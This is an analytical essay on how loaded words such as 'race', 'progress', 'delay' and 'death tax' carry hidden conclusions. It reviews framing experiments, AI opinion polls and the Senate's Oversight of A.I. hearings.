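# Loaded words in AI policy: how "race", "progress", "innovation", "safety", "doomer" and "pace" carry conclusions

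## How a word can contain a conclusion

A loaded term describes something and judges it at the same time, so anyone who uses it takes a contested judgment for granted. Rhetoricians have studied such words since antiquity, mostly with examples from courtrooms and parliaments. In the debate about artificial intelligence, people who want fewer rules for AI companies talk about protecting innovation, people who want more rules talk about safety, and people in both camps talk about a race with China. All of these words refer to something real, but a listener who accepts one often accepts the judgment that comes with it.

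Suppose a legislator has a bill that would make the companies building the most capable AI systems wait ninety days after finishing one model before they start training a stronger one. She asks an adviser whether the country should put up with a ninety-day delay. He says of course not, because he sees no reason anyone would want a delay. That afternoon her colleague asks him whether Congress should throw out a ninety-day precaution. He again says of course not, because he sees no reason anyone would throw out a precaution. He has opposed the bill and then defended it without learning anything about AI in between.

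A delay is lost time, so someone who calls the ninety days a "delay" correctly says that training would start later, but also suggests that nobody would gain anything from the wait. A precaution is a step against a danger, so someone who uses that word suggests that a danger exists and that waiting reduces it. The legislator needs to find out whether the wait would achieve anything, and both questioners had already assumed an answer in their choice of noun.

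### The proposition nobody states

To beg the question is to assume the point in dispute, as when someone explains that opium causes sleep because it is soporific, or sleep-inducing. Aristotle listed this fallacy. In *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham added that a speaker can commit it with a single name, and that listeners are then least likely to notice it.

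He sorted names into three groups. Neutral names, such as "desire" or "habit", only identify a thing. Eulogistic names, such as "industry" or "piety", add general approval, and dyslogistic names, such as "avarice", add general disapproval. A speaker who uses a eulogistic or dyslogistic name therefore asserts both what the sentence openly states and that the thing deserves praise or blame. This second claim usually needs proof but rarely gets it, because the speaker hasn't stated it openly.

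One of Bentham's examples was "innovation", which in his day was an insult. An opponent of reform could hardly condemn an "improvement" without contradicting himself, since an improvement is good by definition, so he called it an innovation. By its etymology the word meant only something new, and improvements are new, so no one could immediately show that he was misusing it. But habit had given the word the sense of something new and bad. Speakers now use it as praise. The word still describes something new, but the judgment it carries has reversed, which is good evidence that a word's judgment can be separated from its description.

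The argument theorists Macagno and Walton break this hidden reasoning into steps. Their example in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language* (2010) is the sentence "Bob is a traitor". Bob betrayed his friends' trust, and a traitor is someone who betrays another's trust, so Bob is a traitor. Traitors are bad, so Bob is bad. Anyone who trusts a traitor risks betrayal, which is undesirable, so nobody should trust Bob. One noun takes the listener from a fact about Bob to advice on how to treat him. In *Emotive Meaning in Political Argumentation* (2019), an analysis of Donald Trump's campaign speeches, they call such inferences micro-arguments, which a listener can check like any other argument. According to *The Acts of Defining* (2014), naming a thing rests on a factual premise and a definition, and a listener can reject either.

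Suppose a critic calls an AI company's release of a new model "reckless". The critic is claiming that the company knew of a serious risk and released the model anyway. The critic is also blaming the company, because recklessness means running a risk that a careful person would not run. The company can deny that it knew, or admit that it knew and argue that a careful company would have done the same. But it can't easily accept the word "reckless" and refuse the blame. Philosophers call such words "thick" because they describe and evaluate together, whereas "bad" gives almost no description and "early" need not imply any evaluation.

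### Presupposition and redefinition

A loaded word's position in a sentence affects whether the speaker is claiming something or assuming it. "The release was reckless" makes a claim that a listener can dispute. "The reckless release will drive customers away" makes a claim about customers and presupposes that the release was reckless. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted whether the speaker affirms or denies it, so one way to test for it is to negate the sentence. "The reckless release will not drive customers away" still assumes that the release was reckless. Similarly, "Who will win the race?" presupposes that there is a race, and so does the answer that nobody will win it.

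Macagno and Walton compare this with the lawyer's loaded question, "have you stopped using drugs?", and with a prosecutor who tells a jury that "this criminal" faces a terrible charge, when the trial exists to establish whether the defendant is a criminal. A listener who objects has to interrupt the conversation and challenge the speaker's right to use the word, which is more awkward than disagreeing with a claim. The speaker then has to prove the point, but if nobody objects, everyone proceeds as though they had agreed on it.

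Objecting to a loaded word can work, though. In one reprinted exchange, the Reverend Barry Lynn complained that the head of a government department was holding "a daily religious ritual". When his interviewer, Matthews, said that "ritual" was a loaded term, Lynn immediately conceded the point and switched to "prayer session", a description he could support.

A speaker can also rely on a definition without stating it, as if everyone already accepted it. Macagno and Walton (2014), in *What Our Words Hide*, rank this as the most powerful way of defining a word in a debate. When the speaker states the definition openly, it can be what the American philosopher Charles Stevenson called a persuasive definition, in a 1938 essay in *Mind* reprinted in *Facts and Values*. A persuasive definition gives a word a new meaning so that the praise or blame the word already carries applies to something else.

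Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired those qualities, so the word became a compliment in itself. They began to use it for others they admired, and its meaning blurred. Then a man who valued imaginative sensitivity, and thought little of visits to museums, announced that the *true* meaning of culture was imaginative sensitivity. If his neighbours accept this, their admiration moves from the well-read to the sensitive, though he has given them no reason for the change. Stevenson called such words "prizes" that each speaker tries to award to the qualities he likes. The usual signs of this are "true" and "real", as in a joke he borrowed from Aldous Huxley about brewers' trade papers, in which true temperance means claret with every meal and several whiskies afterwards.

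Stevenson did not think all of this was cheating. The nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet" were withholding praise, but they were also pointing to real differences between Pope's work and Shakespeare's or Milton's, which readers could check for themselves. Stevenson worried about people who accept the label without checking.

### Four questions, and a tax

These accounts come down to four questions that anyone can put to a loaded term:

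1. What does the word describe?
2. What judgment does it add?
3. Which unstated premise links the two? (The unstated premise is whatever must be true for the judgment to follow from the description.)
4. Has anyone argued for that premise?

People who criticize rhetoric tend not to ask whether a loaded word describes something correctly. They should, because most loaded words that catch on do. They should also ask whether a good argument supports the conclusion the word carries. If one does, the word may be the right one, and critics who don't check are only complaining about tone.

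The fight over the American estate tax is a good test of these questions because both sides discussed their vocabulary in public. The federal government taxes the transfer of large fortunes at death. In 2001, about 50,500 estates owed the tax, roughly 2 percent of that year's 2.4 million deaths, according to the Tax Policy Center's *I was framed!*. Opponents called it the "death tax". Popik, in *Death Tax (estate tax)*, traces the phrase to the nineteenth century, when it was a general name for taxes due at a death, and notes that "death taxes" appears in the Internal Revenue Code. A Wisconsin newspaper used it in 1887 while discussing a proposal for such a tax, according to *Death tax" predecessor "Death duty*. The hostile use came in the 1990s. Jack Faris of the National Federation of Independent Business popularised it, and the Republican pollster Frank Luntz spread it through the party.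 In a memo quoted in Business Insider's *Republicans say 'death tax' while Democrats say 'estate tax'*, Luntz advised anyone who wanted to abolish the tax to "call it a death tax".

"Death tax" describes a tax that a death triggers. When Terry Gross pressed Luntz in Fresh Air's *Frank Luntz Explains 'Words That Work'* (2007), he asked her what event causes the tax to apply, and he was right on that point. His book, quoted in the web entry *Death tax* (2018), adds an analogy: people pay sales tax when they buy and income tax when they earn. Dorf on Law's *Dishonest Tax Rhetoric, Part 3 of 3* (2007) has a good reply. Sales and income taxes are named after the amount the government measures, which here is the estate. "Death tax" is therefore an odd name by the usual convention, though not a false one.

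The judgment is that the tax is an outrage. Luntz told Gross that more and more Americans thought it was wrong to tax a family at death.

A listener can get from the phrase "death tax" to outrage by two different premises. One is the factual claim that people owe the tax because they die, so nearly everyone will owe it. The linguist Tannen (2003), in *Let Them Eat Words*, explains the phrase's appeal this way, but the premise is false, since about 98 deaths in 100 incur no tax. The other is the moral claim that a death is the wrong occasion for taxing a family, however rich the family is. That is a serious position, and a person could hold it knowing all the figures.

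Opponents of the estate tax have argued in print that taxing a death is wrong, but much of the argument was about something else. The same web entry quotes Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation, who said that economists tend to see the estate tax as among the most harmful taxes per dollar raised. If they are right, that is a reason to repeal the tax whatever it is called, but it doesn't show that death is the wrong occasion for a tax. Faris told the *Times* in 2001 that the phrase "death tax" had moved the debate to "the unfairness of the whole tax, not who is paying it". In a Brookings event transcript (2012), a speaker noted that an exemption of three to five million dollars would have spared the vast majority of the federation's members, and yet the coalition held out for full repeal. The phrase can't fully explain that choice, but it suits the strategy, because a larger exemption doesn't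 answer the objection that taxing a death is wrong.

"Estate tax" describes what the government measures, but it also suggests that whoever pays can spare the money. Luntz complained that "estate" made people think of *Dallas* and *Dynasty*, and Tannen, a Democrat, agrees that it sounds like a lot of money. The name implies that only large fortunes owe the tax and that it is fair to tax them. The statistics support the first claim, but the second needs an argument as much as the opponents' premise does. The older name is therefore better supported, but it isn't neutral. Luntz's own polls showed a wide gap in opinion between the two names, while a 2002 experiment described in Good Authority's *Public Relations and the "Death Tax"* (2008) found little difference.

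### When a speaker has earned the word

"Murder" is a loaded word because it both describes a killing and condemns it. The condemnation rests on the premise that the killer acted unlawfully and with intent. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove each element of that premise, the defence challenges the proof, and a jury decides. A reporter who calls the defendant "the murderer" before the verdict is assuming the conclusion. Avoiding the word can also mislead readers, as when a reporter describes a convicted murderer as "a man involved in a death".

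Macagno and Walton similarly argue that emotive words are often reasonable, and that arguments about values can hardly do without them, but that the speaker has to leave them open to challenge. It is a fallacy to use the word to prevent that challenge. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, makes a related proposal about redefinitions, which he treats as promissory notes. The speaker is obliged to give an argument for using the word in the new way, and the listener must be able to see that this obligation exists. The support required ranges from little for an aphorism to a good deal for a definition on which the rest of the case depends.

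Policy arguments have no judge to make a speaker prove that a loaded word applies, and nobody has defined in advance what makes an AI company "reckless", as criminal law defines murder. A speaker has to justify the word to each new audience, and a fair-minded audience may still reject it.

Using bland words doesn't solve this. George Orwell's example was "pacification", which officials used for bombing villages and driving out their inhabitants. Macagno and Walton point out that listeners assume a speaker is being as informative as the occasion requires, so they infer from a mild, general word that nothing worse happened.

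### Vagueness, lying and framing

A vague word, such as "tall" or "soon", has no sharp boundary, but it may express no judgment. "Murder" is loaded even though it has a fairly exact legal definition, because it also expresses condemnation. Words are often both vague and loaded because vagueness makes loading easier. Bentham's example was "order", a word of praise so broad that a minister could apply it to any tyranny, since "the worst order is as truly order as the best". A listener should ask where the boundary of a vague word lies and what reason supports the judgment in a loaded one.

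Using a loaded word is not the same as lying, which means asserting what you believe to be false. Luntz drew this line in an interview for PBS's *The Persuaders*, where he said that a communicator must never lie, but beyond that "you can use almost anything". The tax scholar Daniel Shaviro (2010) nevertheless calls the term "death tax" "offensively dishonest". Luntz's test is whether the words are accurate, and they are, as far as they go. Shaviro objects that the tax base is the estate, that the old name had been standard for decades, and that the new one came out of an effort to change minds. A critic who wants to call the phrase dishonest has to show not only that it is loaded but also that the speakers expected listeners to believe something false, such as that everyone pays the tax.

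Researchers who measure the influence of wording use the broader term "framing effect" for a change in people's judgments that results from how someone words or presents a question or issue. In equivalence framing, the speaker describes the same facts in logically equivalent ways. The standard example is "90 percent survive" and "10 percent die". In emphasis framing, the speaker draws attention to one consideration among several. One article about an AI bill might focus on rivalry with China and another on the risk of accidents, and both might be accurate.

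People often treat descriptions of the same thing as equivalent when they emphasize different facts. Macagno and Walton repeat four descriptions of one event: someone cuts down a tree, a cylindrical organic object rotates from vertical to horizontal, someone murders a tree, and a mean old man destroys a tree that gave pleasant shade. They say that the facts are the same in each, but the facts differ slightly, because the last description adds the mean old man and the shade. Similarly, "death tax" and "estate tax" refer to the same tax, but "death tax" emphasizes the event that triggers it and "estate tax" emphasizes the property that the government measures. Nobody could deduce either fact from the other.

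The distinction affects how to interpret a change of opinion. If people prefer a treatment when they hear "90 percent survive" and reject it when they hear "10 percent die", the wording alone has moved them, since they had the same information both times. If people turn against an AI bill after reading about China, they may have been swayed by a word, or they may have found a consideration they had overlooked convincing.

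## What experiments show about wording and opinion

To find out whether a word changes opinions, researchers randomly assign people to read different wordings and compare their answers. If the groups are large, a clear difference between them almost certainly comes from the text. It is harder to tell whether a word or an added fact caused the difference, because the versions differ by a single word in only some of the experiments below. In others, people read entirely different articles.

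### Classic results

The standard test of equivalence framing is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in *Science* in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. The other group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme.

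If 200 people out of 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people avoid risks when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses, and that the wording determined whether they thought about lives saved or lives lost. In 2014 the Many Labs project, a collaboration of psychologists, repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

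Psychologists disagree about whether even these two descriptions are equivalent. David Mandel argued in 2014 that most readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. They would then expect at least 200 survivors from the first version and at least 400 deaths from the second, so it is reasonable for them to like the programme better in the first version. The effect disappeared when Mandel specified that the numbers were exact, but other psychologists have since reported framing effects even with that clarification.

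Pollsters have found similar gaps with policy words. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981 that 48 percent of Americans would not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 21 percent would "forbid" them. The two answers mean the same thing, so the most likely explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsher.

The gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" is larger still. In the mid-1980s, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked random groups whether the country was spending too little on one or the other. Kenneth Rasinski (1989) reported that 20 to 25 percent said too little went to "welfare", while 63 to 65 percent said the same of "assistance to the poor". Tom Smith (1987) put the average gap at 39 percentage points.

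"Welfare" is a loaded term, since many Americans associate it with people who could work and don't, but Gregory Huber and Celia Paris found in 2013 that the two phrases also bring different programmes to mind. People were more likely to count soup kitchens and homeless shelters as assistance to the poor than as welfare. Someone who wants more money for shelters and less for cash benefits can therefore answer the two questions differently without contradicting herself. Some of the 39 points come from what people think the words refer to, and nobody can tell from the total how much comes from the judgment in "welfare".

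In the best-known experiment on environmental vocabulary, *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) questioned 2,267 Americans. Among Republicans, 44.0 percent agreed that "global warming" was real and 60.2 percent agreed that "climate change" was. Democrats answered nearly the same way to both versions (86.9 and 86.4 percent), so the gap between the parties was 42.9 points for "global warming" and 26.2 for "climate change".

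However, the questions differed in more than the label. The "global warming" version asked whether the world's temperature had been "going up", while the "climate change" version asked whether it had been "changing", which could mean rising or falling. A Republican who believes the climate varies but doubts it is getting warmer should say no to the first question and yes to the second.

The result hasn't held up everywhere either. Soutter and Mõttus repeated the experiment in the United States, Britain and Australia and found no significant effect of the wording, according to *Who's Interested in Global Warming?*. Polls from 2014 were also inconsistent. Hope (2014), in *Does evidence suggest the words “global warming” make people care more*, described a Yale survey in which people cared more about the problem when it was called "global warming". The survey was published two weeks after *Mother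 Jones* had used Gallup polling to argue that the name doesn't matter.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Calling AI development a race is a metaphor, so experiments on metaphors are especially relevant here. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. Both versions included the same statistics, such as a rise in murders from 330 in 2004 to more than 500 in 2007. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

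Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the proposals into enforcement, such as hiring police or building jails, and reform, such as improving schools or creating jobs. Enforcement made up 74 percent of the proposals from students who had read about a beast and 56 percent from those who had read about a virus. When the students underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most, most chose the crime statistics and only 15 chose the metaphor.

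To find out how this worked, Thibodeau and Boroditsky then cut the difference between the versions to one word, "beast" or "virus". The gap remained, at 71 percent for "beast" and 54 percent for "virus". Next they removed the metaphor from the report and had people think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading it. The word then had no effect on people's answers, which suggests that they have to connect it with crime for it to influence them. When the metaphor was in the opening sentence, 40 percent of the "beast" readers and 22 percent of the "virus" readers wanted to investigate the police or prisons before schools or the economy. When it was in the last sentence, the effect disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think an early metaphor guides how readers interpret everything that follows. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013)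 reports later experiments in which the metaphor still influenced people who chose from a list of policies instead of thinking up their own.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) raised several doubts about the design. Nobody had measured people's opinions before they read the report, or tested a neutral version to find out whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had moved them. The rest of the report was also full of phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could support either metaphor. They therefore ran four experiments that included a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and alternative texts without the supporting phrases. In two of the four, they recorded people's preferences before and after the reading.

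Scores ranged from 0, for people whose two favourite policies were both reforms, to 2, for people who chose two enforcement policies. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average was 1.05 after reading about crime described as a beast, 1.09 as a virus and 1.10 as a problem. The metaphor had no detectable effect, but reading about crime did. In the American experiment that measured opinions twice, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, with much the same change whichever version people read. The same could easily happen with AI. An article about an accident might increase support for regulation because it reminds readers that accidents happen, whatever the writer calls them.

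Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had misclassified one of the policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. Both teams had counted these as enforcement, in line with ratings Thibodeau and Boroditsky had collected in 2011, but new raters in 2014 considered them closer to reform. After reclassifying them and combining Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that 34.0 percent of "beast" readers and 29.6 percent of "virus" readers preferred enforcement. Under the old classification of the same data, "virus" readers were more inclined towards enforcement than "beast" readers. The new ratings are a legitimate reason for the change, but I wouldn't put much weight on a result that reverses when someone reclassifies a single answer.

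In a cleaner test that left out neighbourhood watch, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had 521 people choose between more street patrols and education reform. Among people who read crime described as a "beast", 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who read it described as a "virus", a difference of 7.6 points. The difference between parties was almost 22 points, with 70.7 percent of Republicans and 48.8 percent of Democrats choosing patrols. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had written that a single metaphor could shift opinion by more than the difference between the parties. In this later test the shift was about a third of that difference, so a one-word metaphor probably does influence people, but not by much.

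### When people hear both sides

In all of these experiments, each person read one version and no argument against it. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault pointed out in 2004 that politics rarely works this way, since politicians attack each other's descriptions. In one of their experiments, some people heard government spending on the poor described as a way to help people get ahead, others heard it described as a cause of higher taxes, and a third group heard both descriptions. People who heard only one description tended to move towards it, while those who heard both mostly took the side that matched the political principles they already held.

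Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) argued that a consideration affects someone's opinion only if she knows about it, thinks of it at the time and finds it relevant. A one-sided message can work just by making her think of one consideration, such as taxes. When an opponent makes her think of another, the first message loses that advantage, and she has a reason to compare the two. In their experiments, which included one on limiting urban growth, two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. A strong argument beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often, and a weak argument sometimes pushed people towards the other side.

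This is fairly reassuring about loaded terms in public debate, but only when somebody objects to them. If one senator calls a bill a delay and another calls it a precaution, listeners hear both judgments and can compare them. But if both senators assume the country is in a race and disagree about how to win it, their disagreement doesn't test whether there is a race.

### Experiments about AI

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, came close to testing the effect of names alone. They gathered ten names that researchers had used for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. Each of 397 people, most of them British, received one name and rated whatever it brought to mind. "Artificial intelligence" seemed less familiar than "algorithm" or "computer program", more capable than "algorithm", and more humanlike than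 "computer program". The names accounted for 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the software seemed, but only 11 percent in how complex it seemed.

The participants also judged whether the software would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The name made no significant difference to these judgments. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing the software with a human may have led people to treat all ten names as meaning "not a human".

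In a second experiment, 622 people read about an employee named Chris. In one story a system assigned him maintenance work in a factory, and in another it evaluated his calls with customers. A comparison group read about a human manager. People thought the decision was fairer, and trusted it more, when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it came from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted a "robot" more than "artificial intelligence". But the name did not affect their answers to seven questions about whether the procedure was just. The stories included almost nothing about how the system worked, so the name was one of the few clues readers had, and it was reasonable to use it. People who know what a system does and how often it fails would have less need to rely on its name.

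In an early experiment on rivalry with China, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at the University of Oxford, told all respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning (GovAI, 2019). *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains that some respondents then read a short news item. One version urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior National Security Council official. Another warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. A third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

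Respondents then considered two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Only the version with Musk's quotation had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent in GovAI's account. Three messages and two statements gave six chances to find an effect, so one clear result is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. It is also odd that the same warning worked with Musk but not with Hawking.

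On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (-0.05). Many people evidently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating, though those who read Musk's warning were more likely to see one.

The experiment can't show what effect the race frame has, because every participant received it. Even participants who read no news item had just learned that an arms race was beginning. Testing the frame would require a group that read about American and Chinese investment in military AI without any mention of a race.

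Longer messages seem to have larger effects. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed some people a sentence about AI improving lives and others a sentence about AI bringing dangers and perhaps ending humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 percent after the hopeful sentence, 55 percent after the frightening one and 58 percent with neither. Pictures, including some of menacing film robots, had no effect.

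Opinions moved further in a May 2024 experiment in which Americans read a whole mock news article instead. One article, of about 400 words, described how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, and the other predicted harm in the same areas. On a seven-point scale, the favourable article raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points and the critical one lowered them by 0.80. The critical article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the favourable one did not reduce it.

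The researchers sensibly removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. But people in the comparison group had no article to skip, so the remaining groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they had read. A bigger problem is that the two articles made different claims. Someone who reads that AI will put people out of work, believes it and then wants more regulation has responded to a reason rather than to the wording.

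Some critics of AI companies worry that stories about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

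The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would fit the idea that existential warnings distract from those harms. But this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for testing many hypotheses, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

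Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in campaigning and policy organisations, argue that extinction messages have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. But messages about jobs and extinction describe different dangers. Campaigners can learn from the success of a jobs message what people care about, but not which danger is greater.

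### Polls that seem to disagree

Opinion polls also vary in wording, though usually no one assigns the versions at random. Three organisations have recently published results that seem hard to reconcile. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of Americans consider American leadership in AI important. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), the corresponding figure is 43 percent. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most voters would accept losing that leadership in exchange for stricter rules. Swartz works for Change Research, the polling company that conducted the surveys he describes.

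The table gives the questions as the pollsters describe them.

| Poll | Who answered | Question | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 adults, spring 2025 | How important is it for the United States "to be the world leader in AI development and use"? | 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest) | 72 percent chose 6 or higher; 37 percent chose 10 |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | How important is it for the United States "to be the world's leader in developing" AI? | From "extremely" to "not at all" important | 43 percent extremely or very; 34 percent somewhat; 22 percent not too or not at all |
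| Change Research | 2,299 registered voters, March 2025 | Stricter rules at home, "even if it made American companies less competitive globally"? | A preference for or against stricter rules | A majority for stricter rules |
| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China"? | A forced choice | A majority for stricter rules |

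RAND and Pew asked almost the same question, except that RAND asked about the use of AI as well as its development. Most of the difference between RAND's 72 percent and Pew's 43 percent comes from which answers each organisation counted. RAND counted everyone above the midpoint of its scale. It would have reported about 45 percent if it had counted only those who chose 9 or 10, and Pew would have reported 77 percent if it had also counted those who said "somewhat important". The surveys took place more than a year apart, and their scales differ too much to show whether opinion changed in between.

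RAND and Pew asked how much people value American leadership, while Change Research asked whether they value it more than strict rules. A voter can rate leadership at 9 out of 10 and still put safety first, and the March 2025 survey found majorities both for stricter rules and for maintaining the American lead. RAND therefore goes too far when it gives "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a contest that the country must win. Its respondents said that leadership was important, but RAND didn't ask what they would give up for it.

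The trade-off question also has problems. "Ceding the lead" presupposes that the United States is ahead of China, but only 12 percent of the adults in Pew's survey said it was. Three times as many said China was ahead, and a third were not sure. And because the rules would only "potentially" mean losing the lead, voters who expect no loss can choose them without giving anything up. The result shows that the argument about China doesn't stop most voters from supporting rules, but it doesn't show how large a loss they would accept. To find out, a pollster could specify the loss, such as Chinese companies being a year ahead, and could ask half the sample the reverse question of whether they would keep the lead even if it meant weaker rules.

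Polls about slowing AI down need the same care, because "slow", "pause" and "ban" name different policies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 American survey that covered both slowing development and banning some advanced systems. It found broad support for regulation, which was higher among people who trusted the government and lower among people who trusted AI companies. The paper classifies slowing as "soft" regulation and banning as "strong", so an organisation that reported the two together as support for "stopping AI" would mislead its readers. AI has also changed a great deal since the survey was taken.

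Researchers can track opinion over time by keeping the question fixed. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that asks new American respondents the same questions every day. By 31 May 2026 it had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people. The questions may still be biased, but changes in the answers can't come from changes in the wording.

### From minutes to years

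Most of these experiments took only minutes. Langer's second one took four minutes on average, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky's online experiments took five or six. Participants read something once and gave an opinion immediately. In a 2010 study, Chong and Druckman showed people opposing messages days or weeks apart and found that the effect of the earlier message tended to fade, so most people gave more weight to the latest one. A seven-point difference right after reading might therefore be gone within a month. But people who follow AI policy hear the same few words every day for years. Repetition could strengthen the effect or make people stop noticing the words, and experiments with a single reading can't show which.

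The participants were also members of the public, and legislators write the laws. In 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and found that the way they described the options strongly affected which risks the politicians would take. Still, no survey reproduces the conditions of a vote on an AI bill, when a legislator has staff, lobbyists, party leaders and constituents to consider, and usually months to decide.

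A word can also influence policy without changing anyone's opinion of AI. If a committee decides that its subject is competition with China, it may invite military experts and leave out specialists in discrimination, and the choice of witnesses determines which problems it hears about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar point about Hoes and Gilardi's result. People who read about extinction may remain just as worried about present harms, even as governments and funders shift attention and money away from those harms. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom the review cites, argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. Testing that claim means following particular words through hearings, bills and company statements. Nobody assigns the wording there at random, so other causes are much harder to rule out than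 in an experiment.

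## Progress: the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings, 2023 to 2024

"Progress" usually means a change for the better, so calling a development progress implies approval of it. In discussions of AI, the word often means that new systems can do things older ones couldn't. That is easier to measure than whether people are better off as a result, which is a separate question. The Senate had a good opportunity to ask it in 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for less than six months and Congress had barely begun to consider laws for it.

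Between May 2023 and September 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held six hearings titled "Oversight of A.I." Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired them, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The first three dealt with AI legislation in general, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of people who had worked at AI companies.

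In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six hearings, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of up to six lines and grouped them into themes. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop AI from developing, and that American AI expresses American values. On the benefits, William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, spoke of "tremendous benefits to society" in health care, education, climate and other fields. Leach argues that these beliefs helped companies steer lawmakers away from strict rules.

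Leach quotes passages she considers representative but doesn't count statements, so her method can show that an idea came up, but not how much it dominated the hearings. She is the paper's sole author and mentions no second coder who checked how she sorted the passages. She also set out to look for ideas about technological progress and for industry's view of the public interest, so it isn't surprising that she found them.

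Her witness totals are also inconsistent, with 21 in one place and 16 in another, where she says ten represented the industry. Her appendix lists 21 people, of whom eight have "tech industry" as their only label. Five more have that label alongside academic or ethics research, or used to work in the industry. One of the five is Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who told senators that for-profit companies should not run the research on defending humanity against rogue AI. Leach's claim that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the industry therefore depends on counting some of the industry's critics as its representatives.

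### Better at what?

In the official record of the second hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), speakers use "progress" to mean different things. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the past 80 years had brought a lot of progress towards machines that match people at everything, meaning progress in capability. Bengio said open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, was great for scientific progress, meaning progress in knowledge. Russell later said nuclear engineers had also made progress by going from tolerating one major core accident every 10,000 years to one every 10 million. There he meant that people were safer, which is one way for their lives to improve.

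If a new AI model is twice as good as the last one at designing drug molecules, it is more capable. If chemists test its molecules and learn how a disease works, scientific knowledge has grown too. But patients are no better off until a drug has passed its trials and they can get it. The same skill could help someone make a weapon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the subcommittee that his company had spent six months studying this with biosecurity experts. They found that models at the time could supply some of the missing steps in producing a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two or three years.

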